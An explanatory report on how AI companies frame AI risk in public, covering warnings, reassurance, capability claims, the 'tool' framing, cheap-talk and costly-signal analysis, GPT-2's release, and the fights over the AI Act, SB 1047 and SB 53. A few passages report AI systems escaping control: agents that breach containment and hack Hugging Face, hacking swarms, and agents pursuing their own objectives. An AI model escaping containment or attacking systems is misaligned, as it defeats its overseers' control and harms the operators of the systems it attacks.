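# How technology companies talk about AI risk: warnings, reassurance, promises of AGI and the claim that AI is only a tool

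## What companies say about AI risk, to whom, and what they stand to gain

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), or sell the chips and computing power it runs on, often talk publicly about its dangers. Some executives have warned that AI could escape human control. Others have dismissed such warnings as unscientific or presented AI as an ordinary product, and one company may send several of these messages within a year. The main companies involved are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind; Microsoft; Meta; and the chipmaker Nvidia.

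*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies, points out that regulators and researchers cannot inspect how a company manages the risks of its own systems. They have little to go on besides public statements, which are a poor substitute because a company may keep quiet about a risk it handles well or publish a statement about one it ignores.

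A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most mental work, though companies' definitions differ. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field. Both AGI and superintelligence describe what a system can do. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, says a system could reach AGI and still change little if people were slow to adopt it. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future.

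### Four kinds of message

A *risk warning* is a company's public statement that its own or similar technology could cause serious harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave one in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), writing that nobody is ready for what a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence would bring.

A *reassurance* is a statement that a danger is small, under control or outweighed by benefits. Two weeks after Pachocki's essay, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang put the chance that AI will end the world by 2030 at "0%", according to Revell (2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*).

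A *capability claim* is about what a system can do now or will do by some date. Fortune (2026) reported one from OpenAI, which said it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

*Tool framing* presents AI as an instrument that people use, with no aims of its own. In July 2026, Huang said people should treat agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps of a task by themselves, as tools and not as humanlike beings (Liang, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang says AI agents are tools, not humanlike beings*).

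The same sentence can warn about a model and advertise it. Pachocki wrote that models are "becoming superhuman in their ability to break in and out of computer systems", which describes a threat to hospital security staff and a product to buyers of security software. The overlap is hard to avoid because calling a machine dangerous implies that it can do something. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, that Anthropic said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On the same page, Anthropic warned that the fallout could be severe if such abilities spread, and said that participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens after using their free credits.

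Calling AI a tool is reassuring because a tool has no aims and so cannot turn on its owner. Pachocki rejected this framing because he predicted that some agents will pursue objectives of their own.

### The audiences

What a message earns depends on who hears it. The entries below are inferences from each audience's interests, not measured effects.

| Audience | Risk warning | Reassurance | Capability claim | Tool framing |
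|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Attracts buyers who want protection; scares off cautious ones | Eases the purchase; backfires after an accident | Sells the product; disappoints if the product fails | Makes AI familiar; weakens the pitch that it can work alone |
| Investors | Hints at a huge market; also at lawsuits and strict rules | Steadies the share price; creates liability if false | Raises the valuation; creates liability if false | Suggests a steady business; shrinks the dream |
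| Recruits and staff | Draws people who care about safety; loses them if nothing follows | Keeps those who dislike alarm; repels the worried | Draws the ambitious; alarms some of them | Calms; bores those who came to build AGI |
| Legislators | Earns a say in new rules; may bring harsher ones | Delays rules; costs credibility later | Wins support and contracts; invites controls | Moves duties onto users; fits agents badly |
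| Courts | Shows that users had notice; shows that the company knew | Gives plaintiffs a promise to quote | Gives plaintiffs a standard to hold the product to | Moves blame to the user; invites product-liability claims |
| General public | Sounds candid; feeds opposition | Calms; sounds self-interested | Excites; stirs fear for jobs | Calms; clashes with chatbots that act like friends |

In *Marketing communication strategies used by high-tech companies*, Mashiah (2025) examined the web messages of thirty AI companies. The companies stressed trustworthiness and power, and they tried to humanize the technology, which fits poorly with the claim that it is only a tool. According to CNAS, governments and businesses tend to be more averse to risk than consumers, who often know much less than the seller about a product's dangers. A developer that depends on corporate contracts therefore has more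 reason to talk about safeguards.

When companies write to investors, "AI risk" mostly means risk to their own business. US-listed companies file an annual report, *Form 10-K*, with the securities regulator, under legal duties that do not apply to an essay on a website. According to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), 43% of companies described AI in these filings as a material risk, while only 23% described it as part of their main business. Most of the risks were legal or competitive, and the competitive ones were mainly about falling behind on AI.

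Some employees hold AI companies to their own warnings about risk. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers left in the weeks before the company's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026. Jacob Coxon said companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence, and Joe Benton said they were underinvesting in safety. The chief executive's audience included these colleagues, rival companies and the press. It also included investors, since Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft prospectus for a share listing. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes the tension between calling for a slowdown and preparing to list shares.

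Legislators hear opposing requests from technology companies. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Huang holds that existing product-liability law already covers the dangers, according to *Законы не нужны* ("Laws are not needed"), from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина. His position would leave courts to deal with harm after it happens. Critics accuse those who ask for rules of seeking *regulatory capture*, meaning rules shaped to serve the firms they are meant to restrain, and accuse those who oppose rules of protecting sales.

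The general public has fewer ways to influence AI companies, but it has some. CNAS links public anxiety about AI to the fights state and local governments have begun against new data centers, which every AI company needs.

### Developers, chip sellers, cloud providers and open-weight publishers

A model developer sells what its models can do, so a warning about a powerful model also advertises the product. The same warning can lead to rules that delay the developer's next model. A developer would lose more from a slowdown if its rivals did not slow down too. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a coordinated slowdown would allow time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

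Nvidia sells chips to many competing developers, so it gains from the total amount of computing, whichever developer wins. A general slowdown and export controls both threaten that total. Huang has reportedly advised developers to hold back any product whose safety they doubt. A chip seller loses little from this, because the developer bears the delay and has already bought the chips. Critics quoted by РБК-Украина argue more broadly that Nvidia, as the main beneficiary of the AI boom, profits from the absence of new restrictions.

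Cloud providers rent out computing power and resell access to models. The Anthropic page lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft both as partners in securing software against Mythos-class attacks and as channels through which participants can buy Mythos. Warnings about hackers suit this business fairly well, and better than warnings that developers are losing control of their models, since corporate customers have to trust what they rent. Google and Microsoft also build their own models, so they seldom speak only as cloud providers or only as developers.

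The publisher of an open-weight model lets anyone download the *weights*, the numbers that make the model work. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* explains that openness comes in degrees: some developers publish only technical papers, while others publish the weights, the training data and the code. Once the weights are out, anyone with enough skill can remove the safeguards, and the publisher cannot recall the model. A closed developer who says dangerous models belong behind controlled access is therefore arguing against the open publisher's business and in favor of its own. Describing AI as a tool suits the open publisher better, because it places responsibility on the user. Huang also promotes open models, and Nvidia sells chips to run them.

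Companies' positions partly predict what they say about AI risk. Saeri and colleagues checked which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged anywhere in its public documents. Among the 100 largest companies, developers of general-purpose models acknowledged 8.1 on average, infrastructure providers 4.7 and companies that deploy AI 3.0, with many companies counted in more than one group. But 11 of the 13 developers acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals. None of the 100 acknowledged the danger of racing at the expense of safety, which experts had rated among the most severe. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample, because it covered only listed companies. The gap between these documents and Pachocki's essay may also partly reflect the type of document, since the sample relies heavily on annual reports, which are rarely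 written to alarm readers.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when it takes no money or effort to make, does not bind the speaker and cannot be checked. Such talk can still inform the listener, and *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows when, using the example of a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco, that does not know her ability.

Suppose first that Sally enjoys a demanding job only if she is able, and otherwise prefers an easy one. Lying would get her the job she likes less, so Rayco can believe her. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and she wants it either way. In Farrell and Rabin's numbers, a low-ability Sally gets 2 from the demanding job and 1 from the easy one. She will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim. In an intermediate case, Sally wants to seem somewhat abler than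 she is, but not so able that she gets work she cannot do. Rayco cannot trust an exact figure from her, but a rough statement can still carry information. The further apart their interests are, the rougher it has to be.

Farrell and Rabin's listener starts with the literal meaning of the words and then asks, "Why would she want me to think that?" When an AI company tells a hospital where its model fails, their interests are nearly aligned, since both lose if the hospital relies on the model there. When a company tells investors that AGI is near, their interests seem less aligned. Public warnings of catastrophe mostly fall in between, because the company shares everyone's interest in avoiding the catastrophe but would also like to be thought ahead of its rivals. If that is right, "this could be very dangerous" deserves more trust than an exact date or percentage from the same speaker.

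A *costly signal* is a statement or act that would be expensive for someone who did not mean it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described four kinds in 2023 and applied them to AI:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment, for example to test models, that is embarrassing to break.
- *Sunk costs* are paid at the start, as when a company builds testing facilities.
- *Installment costs* fall due later and keep falling due, as with lasting outside verification.
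- *Reducible costs* are paid up front, but the signaler can earn them back over time, for example through research that makes models easier to interpret.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Announcing this publicly made it harder for the company to back out. The access is also an installment cost, meaning one that continues over time, because the evaluators could find something awkward in any later month. *Project Glasswing* is harder to judge as a signal. Anthropic promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and up to $100 million in credits for using its own model, but free use of a product is also a common way to win customers. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls the property that matters here *fakeability*,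 which is how easy or hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the statement if the company believes it ÷ chance of the statement if it does not)

The following numbers are invented. A reader starts out 20% confident that a company believes in the danger it describes, so the prior odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25.

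| What the company does | Chance if it believes the danger | Chance if it does not | Ratio | Posterior odds | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning that also sells | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.375 | about 27% |
| Issues a warning that costs it a good deal | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 1.5 | 60% |

A warning is stronger evidence of sincerity the more likely sincere companies are to issue it relative to insincere ones. A sincere company is less likely to issue the costly warning than the profitable one, but the costly warning does much more to raise the reader's estimate that the company is sincere. If a company never issues the costly warning, that estimate falls only from 20% to about 16%, because most sincere companies in this example do not issue it either. A second profitable warning would raise the estimate to 36% if it were independent of the first, but the same sales motive can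 produce both, so repetition adds less evidence than it seems to.

Most disagreements are about the 0.05, the chance that an insincere company would do the costly act. If a supposedly costly act brings enough attention or new business, that chance might be 0.2, and the ratio falls back to 1.5. Critics such as the columnist Parmy Olson are in effect arguing for the higher figure. In The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, she calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch".

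### Sincerity, truth and self-interest

The 60% in the example measures only whether the speaker is sincere. Whether the statement is true and whether it serves the speaker are separate questions. People arguing about AI companies often treat an answer to one as an answer to another, usually by concluding that a statement is false because the company profits from making it.

Anthropic's claims about its model Mythos raise separate questions about accuracy, commercial interest and sincerity. The company reported that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw, since patched, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Programmers can examine the flaw without judging Anthropic's motives. The report also clearly served Anthropic, which had a model to sell. Neither the flaw nor the commercial benefit shows what Anthropic's executives believe about the dangers of the next model.

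Nvidia's interest in the answer is likewise a reason to look for other evidence about Huang's "0%", but it doesn't show whether he believes the figure or whether the figure is right. Huang and Amodei could both be right, because Huang denied that AI will end the world by 2030, while Amodei's near-term fear in his September essay was that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet through a network of hijacked machines, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

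## 2014 to 2023: From founders' warnings to a request for regulation

In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Kedmey (2014) quoted his most vivid phrase in the headline *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. In a longer quotation published by CSER, Cambridge University's existential risk center, Musk also leaned toward regulatory oversight, perhaps international. He did not run an AI laboratory at the time, but Manchester University notes that he had been an early investor in DeepMind, which Google had since bought.

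A few months later, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up funder Y Combinator, gave a fuller argument in two blog posts about what he called superhuman machine intelligence. In the first, he described it as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He argued that such a machine could wipe people out even if it were indifferent to them rather than evil, because almost any goal could make use of resources that people are using.

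The second post asked governments to regulate. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates it to the first week of March. Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, wanted a new US agency and made several specific proposals:

- Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how.
- Beyond a certain checkpoint, developers would work only on computers cut off from networks, and a person would have to approve each round of self-improvement.
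- Governments would fund groups that complied, especially those doing safety research.

Altman doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except accidents, and he wanted to slow innovation as little as possible. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

### Danger as a reason to build

On May 25, 2015, less than three months after asking for regulation, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He therefore thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first, and suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The message is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

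This argument uses a warning about AI as a reason to found a laboratory. If nobody can stop AI and it matters a great deal who builds it first, then anyone who trusts themselves more than the current leader ought to compete, and the case for competing gets stronger as the danger grows. The weakness is that every newcomer can reason the same way, and each one adds to the race that worried the first.

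Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI. His complaint, which HackerNoon republished, gives a hostile account of the email, alleging that Altman sensed an opportunity and offered a nonprofit structure to win Musk's backing. The email confirms what Altman proposed, but not why. He certainly knew that AI could be both dangerous and profitable. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, quotes him telling a conference that AI would probably end the world, but that "there'll be great companies" first. In the same interview, he said that as president he would commit perhaps $100 billion to safety research.

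Musk and Altman announced OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its founding statement, OpenAI wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, or how much it could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". To prevent such damage, the founders proposed spreading the technology widely so that no single company or government would control it.

Critics objected immediately. The essay *Should AI Be Open?*, republished by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the plan to sending every household instructions for building an atomic bomb. Openness protects against a monopoly, but it makes matters worse if the technology is dangerous in anyone's hands. OpenAI had to choose between these two concerns in 2019.

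### GPT-2: what OpenAI withheld and why

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and it could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. AI researchers usually published their finished models. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) instead offered a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset.

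OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. But it called its decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right and that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give others time to discuss the consequences. The announcement also invited people who were excited about cutting-edge language models to apply for jobs.

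OpenAI then released the model in four sizes over nine months.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Fears of fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model this capable; only partners get the larger ones |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups have replicated GPT-2; in one test 72% of readers found its articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles |
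| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* how OpenAI had looked for misuse of GPT-2. They divided possible attackers into people with few skills, programmers able to build a malicious product, and well-funded groups such as those backed by states. They watched online forums where the first two groups might make plans. They found people discussing misuse but nobody carrying it out, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. They believed that media attention to GPT-2 had prompted the discussion. If so, OpenAI's own warning had led some would-be attackers to consider misuse.

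Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that monitoring forums could not reveal what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, produced evidence that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

OpenAI had not solved the problem of detecting machine-written text either. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but in August the company had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If few articles were machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would be wrong about most of the articles it flagged. With 100 machine-written articles out of 10,000, it would catch 95 of them but also flag 495 genuine ones.

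OpenAI released the full model anyway. One reason was that readers found its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, rating it 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72. Other developers had also released larger models since August, so OpenAI now presented the last stage mainly as completing a test of staged release.

### Was the warning about GPT-2 wrong?

The absence of visible misuse could mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that the worst misuse was hidden. The delay probably explains little, because students at Brown University had already published a similar model and anyone with a moderate budget could have trained another. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated the cost at around $50,000 for a month of rented computing, or perhaps twice that after trial and error.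 He pointed out that a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay this, while small groups that might build defenses could not. He still saw some value in a couple of months' notice, which is what computer security researchers give before they publish a flaw, but was undecided about whether OpenAI should release the model.

In June 2024, Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, wrote in *Import AI* that all the predicted misuses of GPT-2 had happened, but mostly much later, with much better systems, and with less significance than he had expected. The most disruptive use was one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade content to make money. Clark thought that OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its list of dangers, and that holding GPT-2 back had provoked others into building copies. He estimated that training a similar model had become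 more than a hundred times cheaper in five years, which made lasting control of it impossible.

So the warning got the direction right but not the timing. This made Clark doubtful about requiring licenses for AI development. He also had a commercial interest in the question, since he had moved to Anthropic, which would have needed a license.

### "Too dangerous to release"

Press coverage of GPT-2 went further than OpenAI's own statement. The day after the announcement, The Independent published *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). OpenAI had said it was concerned about large language models but uncertain about GPT-2 itself. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was partly responsible for the confusion because it had briefed selected journalists in advance, in an email that mixed news about GPT-2 with general arguments about publishing AI research.

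Many researchers were annoyed that OpenAI withheld its large language model. Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the results early while, as far as he knew, no outside researchers had seen the model. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human can also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Mark Riedl made the most precise criticism in a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub. He thought the work was good, but said that withholding the model inflated its reputation, prevented others from checking it, and let OpenAI talk about saving the world. OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could continue sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released.

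Withholding GPT-2 was weak evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, because the company gave up little by doing it. OpenAI lost some goodwill among researchers but no sales, since it was not selling the model. It also gained publicity. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) observed that OpenAI had "catapulted itself into the public eye". OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence of sincerity. It paid for research with outside partners and then published a finding that made its original warning look exaggerated, which a company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to do.

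*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release after the controversy, but gives an example of how easily it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

### Spring 2023: licenses and extinction

By 2023 Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had attracted a million users within days of its launch in November 2022. Newspaper coverage already mixed excitement with fear. Pedersen (2024), in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, examined 44 articles in Canada's Globe and Mail that mentioned both ChatGPT and education, published up to May 20, 2023. Nineteen stressed the overwhelming scope of the technology's abilities, and 17 contained themes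 of vulnerability, fear or existential risk.

Altman set out OpenAI's position in a February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He acknowledged that some people in the field considered the risks of AGI fictitious, and wrote that OpenAI would operate as if they were existential. But he argued that the benefits were so great that society could not and should not give up AGI forever. He preferred to release a series of gradually stronger systems so that people and institutions could adapt, and he suggested that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems.

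On May 16 Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. He proposed a new agency that would license the development of AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits. He reassured the senators that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was "a tool, not a creature". His request for a licensing agency made a strong impression on legislators, who are used to companies that ask to be left alone.

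Two weeks later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn that A.I. poses a 'risk of extinction'*, remarked that even business leaders at the front of the AI boom were giving this warning.

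The Future of Life Institute has listed the signatories by company. Those from OpenAI included Altman, the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the board member Adam D'Angelo. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Lila Ibrahim signed from Google DeepMind, and Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah from Anthropic. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed. The chief executives of Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia did not. All four ran large publicly traded companies with many other products. We can't tell from the missing signatures whether they disagreed, disliked the wording or wanted to avoid the subject.

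The sentence was short so that people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it, which also meant that it committed them to very little. It did not explain how extinction might happen, how likely it was or what any signatory would do differently. But it put on record that the heads of three leading laboratories considered extinction a serious enough possibility to name in public, so they could not easily claim later that nobody had thought of it.

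### What OpenAI asked of European legislators

While Altman was asking Congress for a new agency, the European Union was close to passing a law, the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have to manage risks, keep detailed documentation, provide for human oversight and show that the systems comply before selling them. General-purpose models were hard to classify because the same model can write poems or screen job applicants.

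In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME on OpenAI's lobbying, using documents the magazine had obtained from the European Commission. In 2022 OpenAI had argued that legislators should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 as high-risk in themselves, though it conceded that GPT-3 could be put to high-risk uses. On this view, most of the duties would fall on whoever puts the model to a high-risk use.

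OpenAI also objected to a proposed amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. That described OpenAI's main products fairly well. The company recommended dropping the amendment and relying on another part of the law, which required providers to label AI-generated content. It also wanted to be able to update its models quickly for safety reasons without a long new assessment each time.

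Altman took a similar position in public. In London on May 24, eight days after his Senate testimony, he said that OpenAI would try to comply with the European law but might stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave.

OpenAI got much of what it had asked for. The final AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, does not class general-purpose models as high-risk by default and covers them in a separate chapter. Their developers must document how they work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 exceeded the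 threshold. It is unclear how much OpenAI influenced the outcome, since larger companies were also lobbying and ChatGPT's success changed the debate after OpenAI had submitted its arguments.

### Asking for oversight while resisting duties

A company can consistently want strict rules for one kind of system and light rules for another. OpenAI made this distinction in a May 2023 post on the governance of superintelligence. It wanted an international agency to oversee the most powerful future systems, but it wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". OpenAI likened the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies.

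A charitable reading is that OpenAI was worried about future machines and saw the European draft as a poorly targeted attempt to regulate current ones. Altman had worried about superhuman intelligence since 2015, when he had nothing to sell in the field, and even then he asked for rules that would hold back innovation as little as possible. The request for quick safety updates was also reasonable, because a good safety law would not make a developer wait months to fix a dangerous fault.

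The uncharitable reading is that Altman's call for oversight won him goodwill in Washington at little immediate expense, while in Brussels the company tried to reduce a real expense. Licensing in the United States was only an idea, and it would have applied mainly to models that did not exist yet. An established developer with lawyers and money could also have obtained a license more easily than a new competitor. The European duties were close to becoming law and covered products that OpenAI was already selling.

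The disagreement is about where the threshold lies. If GPT-4 had been above it, OpenAI would have been asking for a burden on itself. But in both the European paper and the superintelligence post, OpenAI proposed a threshold that left its own products at the time under lighter rules. A company that honestly believed its products were fairly safe would have done the same, so this doesn't prove bad faith. Still, OpenAI's 2023 request for regulation was weak evidence that it would accept rules that burdened it.

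### The dissenters of 2023

Some prominent people in the industry rejected the warnings altogether. LeCun, the best known of them, called the idea of existential risk from AI "complete B.S." in a 2024 interview quoted by the Future of Life Institute. He thought it was too early to worry about superintelligence because nobody yet had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. Altman had already argued against this kind of reasoning in his 2015 posts, where he wrote that progress might look slow and then speed up very suddenly, and that safety research needs a long head start.

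Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no evolved drives that would make it want to kill anyone. The argument is stronger against the fear of a malicious machine than against Altman's fear of a machine that does harm while pursuing some other goal. Andreessen also borrowed an old analogy from alcohol prohibition in the United States, which Baptists supported sincerely and bootleggers supported because they made money from illegal liquor. He considered some AI executives to be bootleggers, who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

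Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made a similar accusation in October 2023. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. He thought licensing would crush innovation without making AI safer.

The dissenters had interests of their own. LeCun's employer, Meta, had released the weights of its Llama 2 model in July 2023, and a licensing system could have made such releases difficult or illegal. Ng ran a fund that builds AI start-ups, which benefit from cheap and freely available models. Andreessen sat on Meta's board, and his firm invested in many young AI companies that would have struggled to afford a license. The firm had also reportedly bought shares in OpenAI that spring, so he stood to gain from the success of a company whose leaders he was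 criticizing.

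## 2024 and 2025: The turn to reassurance and to competition with China

Congress never created the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023. California came closer to regulating developers of frontier models. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill with weaker requirements than licensing, but most of the large developers still opposed it. Over the next year and a half, several industry leaders talked less about strict oversight and more about prosperity and staying ahead of China.

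### What SB 1047 required

The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. It aimed to prevent catastrophes, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Each developer would have had to adopt a *safety and security protocol*, a plan for testing its models and preventing such harm, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. According to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*, developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down, take "reasonable care" that it did not cause a catastrophe, and send California's attorney general a statement of compliance. The state could have sued companies that failed to meet these duties.

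Much of the argument was about when the state could take action against a developer. The earlier version of the bill would have let the state seek large penalties from a developer with an inadequate plan even if nobody had been hurt. It would also have created an agency, the Frontier Model Division, to write guidance on what plans should contain. In August 2024 legislators dropped the agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. They kept mandatory audits, though a company could ignore an auditor's recommendations.

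### What the companies wrote about it

In July, in the first of two letters, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood, arguing that AI safety was so new that officials might well require the wrong things. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities in it when first applying it to a product. Anthropic wanted each company to write its own plan. The state would punish companies that published no plan or lied about the one they had, and a company would share liability if its poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

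Anthropic defended this liability by comparing AI developers with laptop manufacturers. It argued that no court should blame the manufacturer when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. But a developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. This is a considerable concession from a company that sells such models. However, liability comes after the catastrophe, when the company may be unable to pay for the damage.

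On August 21, after the amendments, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this and still disliked some provisions (Anthropic, 2024). The letter put Anthropic at odds with its main rivals, but Anthropic was not offering to give up much, since Amodei expected the burden to be manageable for companies like his, which already had a similar plan.

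OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should handle chemical, biological and nuclear dangers because they were matters of national security. Kwon warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, and said the country needed a clear federal framework to keep its advantage over China. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision. He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to a state running the safety protocols and a planned oversight board but did not argue that the protocols themselves were unreasonable.

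Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters expressing concerns, as ThePrint reported, and Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavorable to AI development. Meta had a particular reason to worry about liability because it publishes open-weight models. Elon Musk, who by then ran the AI developer xAI, supported the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies, including some from companies that opposed it.

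### The veto and the predictions

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

Because of the veto, nobody can check whether the bill would have driven engineers out of California. But two of Anthropic's predictions did not depend on the bill. Amodei had written that serious misuse of AI in hacking or biology might become possible in as little as one to three years, and that Congress would probably not act in time.

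The prediction about hacking has held up. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that people were already using AI to automate cyberattacks, and Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that a swarm of its agents had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). There is no comparable public case in biology. The prediction was hard to get wrong, since "in as little as" set only the earliest date.

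Amodei was right about Congress too. After the November 2026 elections, advocates on both sides were still discussing what a federal law on frontier models would need to pass. This doesn't refute Kwon, who had not promised a federal law by any date. But in practice, opposing a state law in favor of a federal one that does not yet exist, as he did, leaves companies with no binding rules in the meantime.

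### SB 53, the lighter successor

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law does not require audits or make developers liable for a catastrophe.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
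|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then found the benefits likely greater than the costs | Endorsed it before the final vote |
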